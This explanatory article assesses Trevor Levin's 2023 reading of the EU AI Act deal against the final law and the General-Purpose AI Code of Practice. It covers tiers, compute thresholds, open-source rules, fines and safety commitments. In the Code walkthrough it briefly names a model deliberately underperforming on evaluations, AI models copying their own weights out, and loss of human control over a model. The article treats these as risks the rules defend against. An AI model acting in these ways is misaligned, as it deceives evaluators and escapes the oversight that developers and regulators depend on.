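# Trevor Levin's December 2023 assessment of the EU AI Act deal for frontier models, and how it held up

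## What did Levin's post say about the deal?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators from three EU institutions reached a political deal on it late on 8 December 2023. A week later, Trevor Levin posted an assessment of the deal, *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, to LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who work on AI risk. Levin was then working on AI governance at the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wrote for readers worried about global catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and focused on the requirements the deal would place on the most capable models.

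Levin told readers at the outset that he was no expert on EU policy or politics, that he could have some things wrong, and that he wanted corrections. In the comments he added that he had written the post quickly and without much outside input, though he had talked to about a dozen people in European AI policy over the previous couple of months. He had joined the funder in June 2023, and his staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*, describes his work there as US AI policy grantmaking and strategy, though his portfolio also included EU matters. Earlier he had co-founded a group that runs AI safety programmes for university students and spent a summer as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

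Levin also had no legal text to read, so he worked from press releases, news stories and a thread on X by Sabrina Küspert, who worked on AI policy at the European Commission. The day before his post, the law firm Gibson Dunn had warned in a client briefing, *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), that the final wording was not yet public.

### The law and the November dispute

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where each national government has a vote, each then drafted changes. The three bodies settle such differences in a trilogue, a closed negotiation over a law's final content. Levin compared the Parliament to the US House of Representatives and the Council to the Senate before Americans elected senators directly. A commenter called Sherrinford corrected him on some of this,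 and he thanked them in a footnote.

Levin put the trilogue at about eight months, which looks too long, though nothing else in his post depends on the figure. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* dates the first session to the evening of 14 June 2023, after the Parliament had approved its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28. Gibson Dunn counted almost six months to the deal, and the American privacy group EPIC gave roughly the same figure in *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023).

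The 2021 draft classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict conditions for others and left most alone. It contained very little about the underlying models. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December deal that also predates the final text, suppliers of pre-trained models only had to cooperate with the companies that built products on them. ChatGPT was released days before the Council fixed its position in December 2022. The model behind a product like that is hard to classify by use because it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many other products. The Act's term for it is a general-purpose AI model; in 2023 most people said "foundation model". In its June 2023 position, the Parliament proposed duties for the developers of all such models, including a duty to identify and reduce foreseeable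 risks.

On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against this, arguing that the risk lies in applications of AI and not in the technology itself. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models in place of legal rules, with sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, argued on economic grounds that Europe could not play in the top AI league if it regulated the technology, according to a Reuters story published by Inquirer Technology as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Under this plan, the law could cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

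That example comes from *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), which also looked at the companies behind the change of position. Aleph Alpha, a German developer with money from SAP and Bosch, had an enthusiastic champion in its own government. The chief lobbyist for the French developer Mistral was its co-founder Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital minister until the year before. The Parliament rejected the three governments' proposal. The Commission then drafted a compromise that would require only the makers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer thought the Parliament would find this too weak and expected the talks to run into 2024, an election year.

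Levin gave his impression of what others in the field who worried about catastrophic risk had hoped for. They wanted the Act to cover all sufficiently capable general-purpose models. They wanted no exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, at least from the rules that matter most for safety. Ideally, they also wanted additional restrictions on "very capable foundation models" above some threshold of training compute, which some negotiators had floated in October. They also wanted a strong AI Office, the new Commission body that would supervise general-purpose models, with the freedom to require threat assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity. The Office could work out much of the detail later with standards bodies such as JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes European AI standards.

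### What he took the deal to require

Levin was definite on the main point, that the deal regulated general-purpose models. He was a little more cautious about its structure, writing that there "does appear to be" a version of the October idea, in the form of a separate class of models with systemic risk.

The press releases support his account on both points. All providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies or bodies that develop them and put them on the EU market, would have to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. For models with systemic risk, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the release that Levin quoted for the lower tier, adds requirements for model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assessment and mitigation of systemic risks,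 reporting of serious incidents to the Commission, cybersecurity, and reporting on energy efficiency. Gibson Dunn read the two tiers as a compromise between the three governments, which wanted no rules for these models, and the Parliament, which wanted the same rules for all of them.

Levin understood from Küspert's thread that whether a model belonged in the upper tier depended on its capabilities and "reach", and he guessed that reach meant how widely the model was deployed. The guess was sound. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the negotiators tied reach to user numbers, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

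The deal used training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The Act would presume that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need almost four months to do that many. The negotiators had considered thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26, and a provider could contest the presumption by showing that its model did not pose such risks. Levin reported the figure as what the deal "looks like", and noted that it was ten times lower than the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order of 30 October. He thought it would probably catch GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, but no other current model that he knew of. *AISN #29*, a newsletter from the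 nonprofit Center for AI Safety, named the same two models with fewer hedges. The legal analysis also warned that any compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get more capability out of smaller models, a problem Levin did not discuss.

Levin was unsure how the deal treated open-source models and wrote that somebody with legal or EU expertise should look closely. Küspert had written "no exemptions", which Levin took to mean that open-source models would get no exemption from the systemic-risk rules. Other reports fitted this reading, describing wide exemptions for open source that would end once a model posed systemic risk. But the Washington Post had reported "broad exemptions" without mentioning any such limit, and Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released its LLaMA model openly, was celebrating. Larks, a commenter on the EA Forum, replied that the treatment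 of open-source models was basically the most important part of the Act. Larks could call the law good if its safety rules covered those models, but thought it might be worse than nothing if they did not, since it would add regulatory overhead and give only an appearance of safety.

Two of Levin's guesses about how the upper-tier duties would be specified fit poorly with the documents he had. The Commission had announced that industry, scientists, civil society and others would work with it to develop codes of practice that would put the duties into operation. Levin guessed that this meant JTC 21 and similar bodies, and asked readers who knew Europe better to correct him. But the European Parliament had distinguished codes from standards, saying that providers could rely on codes of practice until harmonised standards, the kind JTC 21 writes, were available.

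His other guess was that the transparency duties were "the main opportunity to develop strong requirements for evaluations". This had some basis, because the technical documentation that every provider had to keep would include the results of its evaluations. But the passage Levin quoted from the Commission's announcement already listed model evaluation and adversarial testing as binding duties for the upper tier, so a reader with only the releases would have looked first to those duties for strong evaluation requirements.

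Levin condensed what the announcements said about enforcement. He wrote that national regulators and the AI Office would share the work, and that companies could face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, whichever was higher. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, the AI Office would supervise the general-purpose rules, and the 7% ceiling was reserved for banned uses of AI. Fines would be capped at €15 million or 3% for breaches of other obligations, and at €7.5 million or 1.5% for supplying incorrect information. The maximum Levin quoted was therefore more than twice what a developer of frontier models would normally have faced. He left open whether the percentage would apply to the revenue of a parent company such as Alphabet or only to that of its AI subsidiary, DeepMind.

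Levin based the start date on a New York Times report of a 12-to-24-month transition. The European Commission had set 12 months for the general-purpose rules, six months for the bans and two years for most of the rest. Levin mentioned the AI Pact, under which companies could volunteer to comply early. He covered everything else briefly, saying that most of the Act dealt with applications. His examples included bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work, and a requirement to label AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. He expected labeling to be easy for video and audio but much harder for text.

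### Why he thought it mattered

The leading AI companies were American and British, but Levin thought the EU had a "moderate amount of leverage" over them because it accounts for about 17% of world GDP. He thought companies would probably comply with rules that made sense and did not cost too much. If the rules were clumsy or very expensive, companies might fight them in court, as they had fought the EU's data protection law, or leave the EU. European regulators could therefore impose only limited costs. In his view, well-chosen rules could make AI a fair amount safer, but the EU could not pause AI development on its own.

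Levin argued that this leverage would reach furthest where the rules applied to training. A company can release one version of a chatbot in Europe and another elsewhere at little expense, but training a foundation model costs so much that no company is likely to train a separate one for Europe. A rule about training therefore applies, in effect, to the model worldwide. Levin said this argument holds insofar as the EU's rules cover training.

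Levin was less optimistic that other governments would copy the EU's rules. The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules abroad, either because companies apply them everywhere or because other governments copy them. Levin noted strong enthusiasm for the second route from the EU and in a GovAI paper, but he had seen few signs of it in the United States or Britain. He thought China might borrow something, and that other countries might too, but these had less influence over frontier developers, so their copying would matter less. The AI policy researcher Markus Anderljung had suggested to him that foreign regulators might defer to the AI Office even where lawmakers copied nothing. If the office found that a developer had not evaluated or secured a system properly before release, officials elsewhere might accept the finding, as many countries' drug regulators apparently do with the US Food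 and Drug Administration.

Levin's last two reasons were political. The EU had adopted fairly strong rules even though industry and its allies in government had mobilised against them, and he took this as a good sign for regulation in similar democracies. He thought the sign was weaker to the extent that powerful open models turned out to be exempt. He also saw the deal as a step towards international agreements. He thought a robust regime would need at least the United States, China, the EU and Britain, and that the EU might be able to connect the United States and China, which distrusted each other.

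### How it could fail, and what he advised

Levin expected the Act to set a general approach and leave much of the detail to the AI Office, the standards bodies and the member states. He thought that, depending on how they used the next few years, the law might push developers strongly towards safer conduct or might fail. He named four ways it could fail: the rules could have too little detail, industry could capture them, legal challenges could bog them down, or they could be so onerous that AI companies left the EU market and ignored the law. He gave no probabilities for any of these.

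Because implementation was important, Levin suggested several ways for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk to help. They could join the standards bodies, which included industry lobbyists and civil society groups with a huge range of priorities, but very few members focused on frontier models. They could work for the AI Office or its national counterparts, which he expected to struggle to recruit people with technical knowledge. He thought candidates would be in decent shape if they knew a good part of an introductory AI governance syllabus. They could also do policy research, especially early-stage work on what governments should aim for, since his contacts in and around the EU institutions had told him they needed more of it. He wanted AI policy people to spend some time understanding the EU and to encourage Europeans with these concerns to stay and work there. He thought the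 events of 2023 were a reason to reconsider the usual view that even Europeans would achieve more in Washington.

A commenter named Akash agreed with the career advice but thought the post overlooked the political and public side of the November fight. In Akash's account, Spain led the governments that wanted to keep foundation models in the Act, well-known figures such as Gary Marcus and Max Tegmark campaigned on the same side, and there were open letters, op-eds and private lobbying. Akash thought many readers might therefore do more good through advocacy than through research, and suspected that Open Philanthropy's funding had tilted the field towards research. Levin agreed that advocacy was an important part of the story and that the community might be neglecting it. But he doubted that effort should have moved away from the policy research that had identified these solutions, or from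 the work on the ground in Brussels. When Akash pressed for examples of what Open Philanthropy would and would not support, Levin, speaking for himself, replied that an increasingly adversarial environment limited how open the funder could be without harming its partners.

Another commenter, who used the name constructive, suggested that there was now less to influence in the EU, where the Act's text was mostly fixed, than in the United States, where everything was still undecided. Levin replied that the text left "tons of very important detail" to standards organisations and national bodies. In January 2024, asked again what had changed his mind, he explained how his view had developed. In the second quarter of 2023 he had noticed that the Act might contain much more than he had thought about the future systems that worried him most. By the third quarter he had come to believe that most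 of the value would lie in implementation, because the same words could produce rules that meaningfully reduced the risks or merely imposed a lot of costs in the wrong places. In November, when France and Germany tried to remove the parts he cared about, he feared that the law might not have much impact after all. The December deal restored most of his optimism, because the negotiators seemed to have concentrated the burden on the most dangerous models and the law now looked very likely to pass.

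No later public assessment of the Act by Levin is known. His LessWrong posts since then cover other subjects, such as California's frontier AI law in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* (2025).

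## Did the final law match his reading of the two tiers?

The final law has the two tiers that Levin described, with the 10^25 FLOP presumption he reported. The exception for open-source models does not extend to the upper tier, which settles the question he wanted an expert to check. He was wrong, or only partly right, about where the evaluation duties would fall, who would enforce the rules for general-purpose models and how large the fines could be.

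The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended parts of it in July 2026 but did not change the tiers, the duties of model providers or the fines for breaching those duties.

### How a model enters the upper tier

Under *Article 51* of the Act's current text, a general-purpose model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

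The compute threshold is part of the capabilities condition. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Under the same recital, the compute total includes the main training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

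Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capabilities condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so this duty can arise before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, but the provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of upper-tier models.

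Reach, the other factor Levin had mentioned, has a smaller role than capabilities in the final law. It comes in mainly when the Commission considers designating a model, for which Annex XIII sets out seven criteria. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. They are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
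- training compute
- the types of input and output
- benchmark results and other evaluations of capability
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The final law keeps the December 2023 deal's presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users, but this settles only one of the seven criteria. A company could supply a modest model to 50,000 European businesses and stay in the lower tier unless the Commission designated it.

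### What each tier has to do

The duties apply even if a developer offers its model only inside its own product, because this counts as placing the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A narrow exception for some internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. The final law therefore covers GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT, unlike the French, German and Italian plan of November 2023.

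*Article 53* sets out the duties of all providers, and *Article 55*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, adds duties for the upper tier.

| Duty | Lower tier | Lower tier, open-source | Upper tier, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
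| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

Levin had looked for strong evaluation requirements in the transparency duties. Those duties, set out in Article 53, let the AI Office ask for the results of a provider's own tests but set no standard for them. The standard is in Article 55, which requires upper-tier providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks.

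Article 55 also covers much of what, by Levin's account, people worried about catastrophic risk had hoped for. Providers must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, which matters because his argument about leverage depended on the rules covering training. But the article is short. It lists no dangerous capabilities to test for, and it sets neither a required level of security nor a threshold above which a risk is too high for release. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available.

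### The open-source question

Article 53 exempts providers of models released under a free and open-source licence from the two documentation duties. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) along with information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

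Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download, shows how this works. For language models, a common approximation is that training compute equals 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a word or part of a word. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

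6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. A model of this size would cross it after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers use, also gives 3.8 × 10^25, but it used the same two inputs, so its figure is not an independent check.

The Act therefore presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk. Unless Meta could rebut that presumption, it would owe all eight duties in the table, whether or not the model's licence met the Act's definition of open source.

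Levin had interpreted Küspert's "no exemptions" correctly. The "broad exemptions" reported by the Washington Post exist, but they remove only two of the four basic duties, and only in the lower tier. LeCun therefore had less to celebrate than the article suggested, at least for Meta's largest models. Larks's verdict on the Act had depended on this point, and the final text met Larks's condition for a good law.

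However, the answer depends on the threshold. Epoch AI puts the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, another downloadable model, at 7.9 × 10^24, both a little under the threshold of 10^25. Such models stay out of the upper tier unless other evidence shows high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates them. As developers get more capability from less compute, more powerful open models could also fall below the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold or add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the technology. The threshold was unchanged in the text as of 27 July 2026.

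### Who is responsible for a modified model

Thousands of people download and alter open models, but Levin did not discuss whether someone who fine-tuned a powerful one would take on its developer's duties. The Commission addressed this in guidelines published in July 2025. Its *General FAQ* says that people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases, and its page on the guidelines says the duties apply only to those who make significant modifications.

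The guidelines use compute as an indicative test here too. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for the upper tier. Hardly anyone who adapts that model will use nearly that much, so in practice the duties stay with Meta. The guidelines are not legally binding, but according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they will guide the Commission's enforcement.

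### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI's later estimates support Levin on the two models he had expected the threshold to catch. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, at 5.0 × 10^25, though it describes both estimates as low-precision. Levin did not mention a borderline case, Inflection-2, which Inflection AI had already announced in November 2023. The company reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the model, right at the threshold. The Act's presumption applies only above that figure, so the rounded number does not show whether it would cover Inflection-2.

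By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, including two from Mistral, which had lobbied against such rules. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule them out. Many of the estimates are rough because developers often disclose too little to calculate compute directly. In those cases, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. A model with an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, could plausibly be on either side of the threshold.

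Even so, the upper tier has grown from a handful of models to dozens, and it will keep growing if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

The lower tier covers many more models. The July 2025 guidelines define general-purpose models as those that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This threshold is a hundredth of the upper tier's. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, though some of these may not generate language.

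Levin had used the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP for comparison. It came from Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The Biden administration had also used the figure in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind. The figure remains in a state law, California's SB 53, according to *The EU AI Act*, an explainer on the EA Forum.

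When Levin wrote, the difference between the two thresholds mattered because no known model had reached the American one. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Three months later, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition. According to the EA Forum explainer, all current frontier models are above both thresholds, so the choice of threshold now matters mostly for models behind the frontier.

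### Enforcement, fines and dates

Enforcement is shared, as Levin described, for the Act as a whole, but not for the rules on general-purpose models, the part he cared about. Article 88, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can only ask the Commission to act.

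The 2026 amendments moved more of this work to Brussels. They made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, even if the system and the model come from different companies in the same group. National authorities still supervise some systems, such as those that police forces and banks provide. A company like OpenAI will therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both its chatbot and the model behind it.

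As in the December 2023 deal, the 7% maximum fine that Levin quoted applies only to prohibited uses of AI. For providers of general-purpose models, *Article 101* limits fines to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion would face a fine of at most €3 billion, compared with €7 billion on Levin's figure. The same 3% limit applies if a provider gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model. For most other companies under the Act, the limit for misleading information is 1%, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. Article 101 mentions the provider's turnover but not parent companies, so it does not directly settle Levin's question about Alphabet and DeepMind.

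Besides fining providers, the European Commission can require them to reduce risks, and it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market, according to its help site for the Act. For a large developer, losing access to that market could cost more than a fine.

Levin reported a transition of 12 to 24 months, and both ends of that range mattered for general-purpose models. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, 12 months after the Act entered into force, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, after 24 months. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include GPT-4 and the first Gemini models, Levin's two examples, as well as Llama 3.1 405B. As of December 2026, Meta does not yet have to meet the Act's duties for Llama 3.1 405B, even though the model is well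 above the threshold.

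## Did the Code of Practice supply the safety requirements he hoped for?

The Code of Practice mostly supplied these requirements for the companies that signed it. Levin said that people worried about catastrophic risk wanted the AI Office to be able to require threat assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity. The Code covers all three in some detail, but it is voluntary, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

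### Codes and standards

Levin guessed that the promised codes of practice would come from JTC 21 and similar bodies. Instead, Article 56 of the final law gave the AI Office the job of organising them. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part. The experts released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

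The code has two chapters for all providers of general-purpose models, on transparency and copyright, and a third, on safety and security, only for the upper tier. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance some other way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

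A harmonised standard carries more legal weight than the code. Once the Commission has accepted one, authorities presume that a company following it complies unless they can prove otherwise. The code is a stopgap until a standard for general-purpose models exists, so JTC 21 could still take on the role Levin expected.

JTC 21 is not yet writing standards for general-purpose models. Its current work covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, according to the European Commission. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is holding back standards for general-purpose models to test the code first.

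Even the high-risk standards are running late. In October 2025 the standards bodies asked JTC 21 to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard to support the Act, which sets out how a provider of AI systems should manage quality. The standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The committee's risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft in May 2026.

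### One model, from training to release

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. To see how they fit together, suppose a company that has signed the code decides on 4 January 2027 to train its first upper-tier model, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and plans to release it on 1 September.

**Before and during training.** The company already knows that the model will pass the 10^25 threshold, so the Act gives it two weeks, until 18 January, to notify the Commission. If it notifies on the last day, the code gives it until 15 February to approve a safety framework. In the framework, the company must explain how it will assess risks, which risk levels it will use, what protections each level will require and who is responsible. It must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than any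 of its current models. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

While the model trains, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen and justified in the framework. For example, it might run automated tests after every 10^25 FLOP. If the results are worrying, it has to look more closely.

**The full assessment.** Before release, the company must assess at least four risks:

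- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

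The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to infrastructure or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

For biological weapons, the company might describe how a small group could use the model to produce a pathogen, then test whether the model helps with the hardest steps. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people in the scenario, and must use methods that reduce the chance of the model deliberately underperforming. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to help. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

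Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least about as safe as a suitable earlier model, or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. With another 20 business days for testing, our company would need to open its call by 7 July.

For each of the four named risks, the company must have defined measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. Suppose its second tier for biological weapons covers models that would let a biology graduate produce a known pathogen, and tests put the new model in that tier. The company then has to add protections, such as filters on answers or access only for vetted users, and repeat the assessment. It can further develop, use or release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable,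 with a margin for error.

**Security.** Throughout this time, the company must protect the model's weights from theft. It must at least plan for insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company's systems. The listed measures include encryption, background checks and limits on who can access the weights. The explicit minimum does not cover foreign governments, but a company that expects them to attack must plan for them too. These duties end when a company publishes the weights, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

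By the release date, 1 September, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report by release and the full one by 22 September. The code does not require the AI Office to approve the model before release.

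The company must normally update the report every six months while the model is among its most capable, and review its framework every year. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and, unless an exception applies, to the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

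If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report runs from the day the company learns of the model's involvement:

| Type of incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

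The chapter's requirements are close to what Levin's contacts had wanted. The scenarios and risk estimates amount to threat assessments, the tests cover dangerous capabilities, and the security section is the most specific part of the chapter. But the contacts had also hoped that the AI Office would be free to impose such requirements itself, and under the code the office mainly receives documents about decisions that companies have already made.

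### Too little detail?

One of the four failures Levin feared was that the rules would be too vague to work. The code is far more detailed than Article 55. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

The chapter gives exact deadlines and an encryption strength, but it also uses "appropriate" more than 40 times, often where companies would most like to know what is enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what this means in practice. They note that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable.

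The chapter defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and its introduction adds that such measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art. The chapter defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers accept as best. Providers therefore have some influence over the standard they have to meet, but a provider that only matches its competitors may still fall short.

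The lack of common risk thresholds is a more serious gap. In the example above, another company with an equally capable model could define its tiers differently, find the risk acceptable and release the model with weaker protections. Both companies would have to justify their tiers to the AI Office, which could compare them, but the code does not set a maximum level of risk that applies to both.

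The exception for models that are about as safe as an earlier one has a similar weakness. A company can compare its new model to one released before July 2025, even if the older model never went through the code's full assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. This exception should matter less for the newest frontier models, because they are much more capable than anything from mid-2025.

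In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the text, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but that the chapter was the best framework of its kind in the world. A practical argument for flexible wording is that evaluation methods change quickly, so a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. The Act's compute threshold is becoming outdated in the same way. The drafters had assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and they urged the Commission to keep its scope limited to the most advanced models. They also asked it to review the code regularly, for example every two years, and to publish guidance in between.

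The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has since added guidance on how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their boards, executives and staff. It gives a detailed checklist for the measure on defining those responsibilities, even though that measure was already one of the longest in the chapter. Companies now have plenty of instructions on procedures, so Levin's fear has not come true there, but it has partly come true on how safe a model must be.

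### Did industry capture it?

Levin also feared that industry would capture the rules. Model providers had better access to the drafters than most participants did, because the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs as well as the general meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that these workshops gave large technology companies privileged access and helped them weaken the code.

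The Code's first draft named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the final version includes it only as one of the examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks. The number of safety commitments also fell, from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final version. This drop is weak evidence of capture, because drafters can merge commitments without removing requirements.

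Many of the code's ideas came from the companies themselves. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading companies had already promised or were doing. The code adds a consequence for dropping these commitments, even though the overlap could suggest that it asks for little that is new. A signatory that drops one loses its agreed way of showing that it complies with the law, while a purely voluntary promise can be dropped quietly.

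Industry probably softened the code, but the evidence does not show that industry controlled it. Several parts of the final text would be hard to explain if it had. Loss of control stayed on the list of risks that every signatory must assess. Companies must also listen to outside evaluators, give them access to models without the usual safeguards, and accept that the evaluators will publish their findings.

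### Who signed

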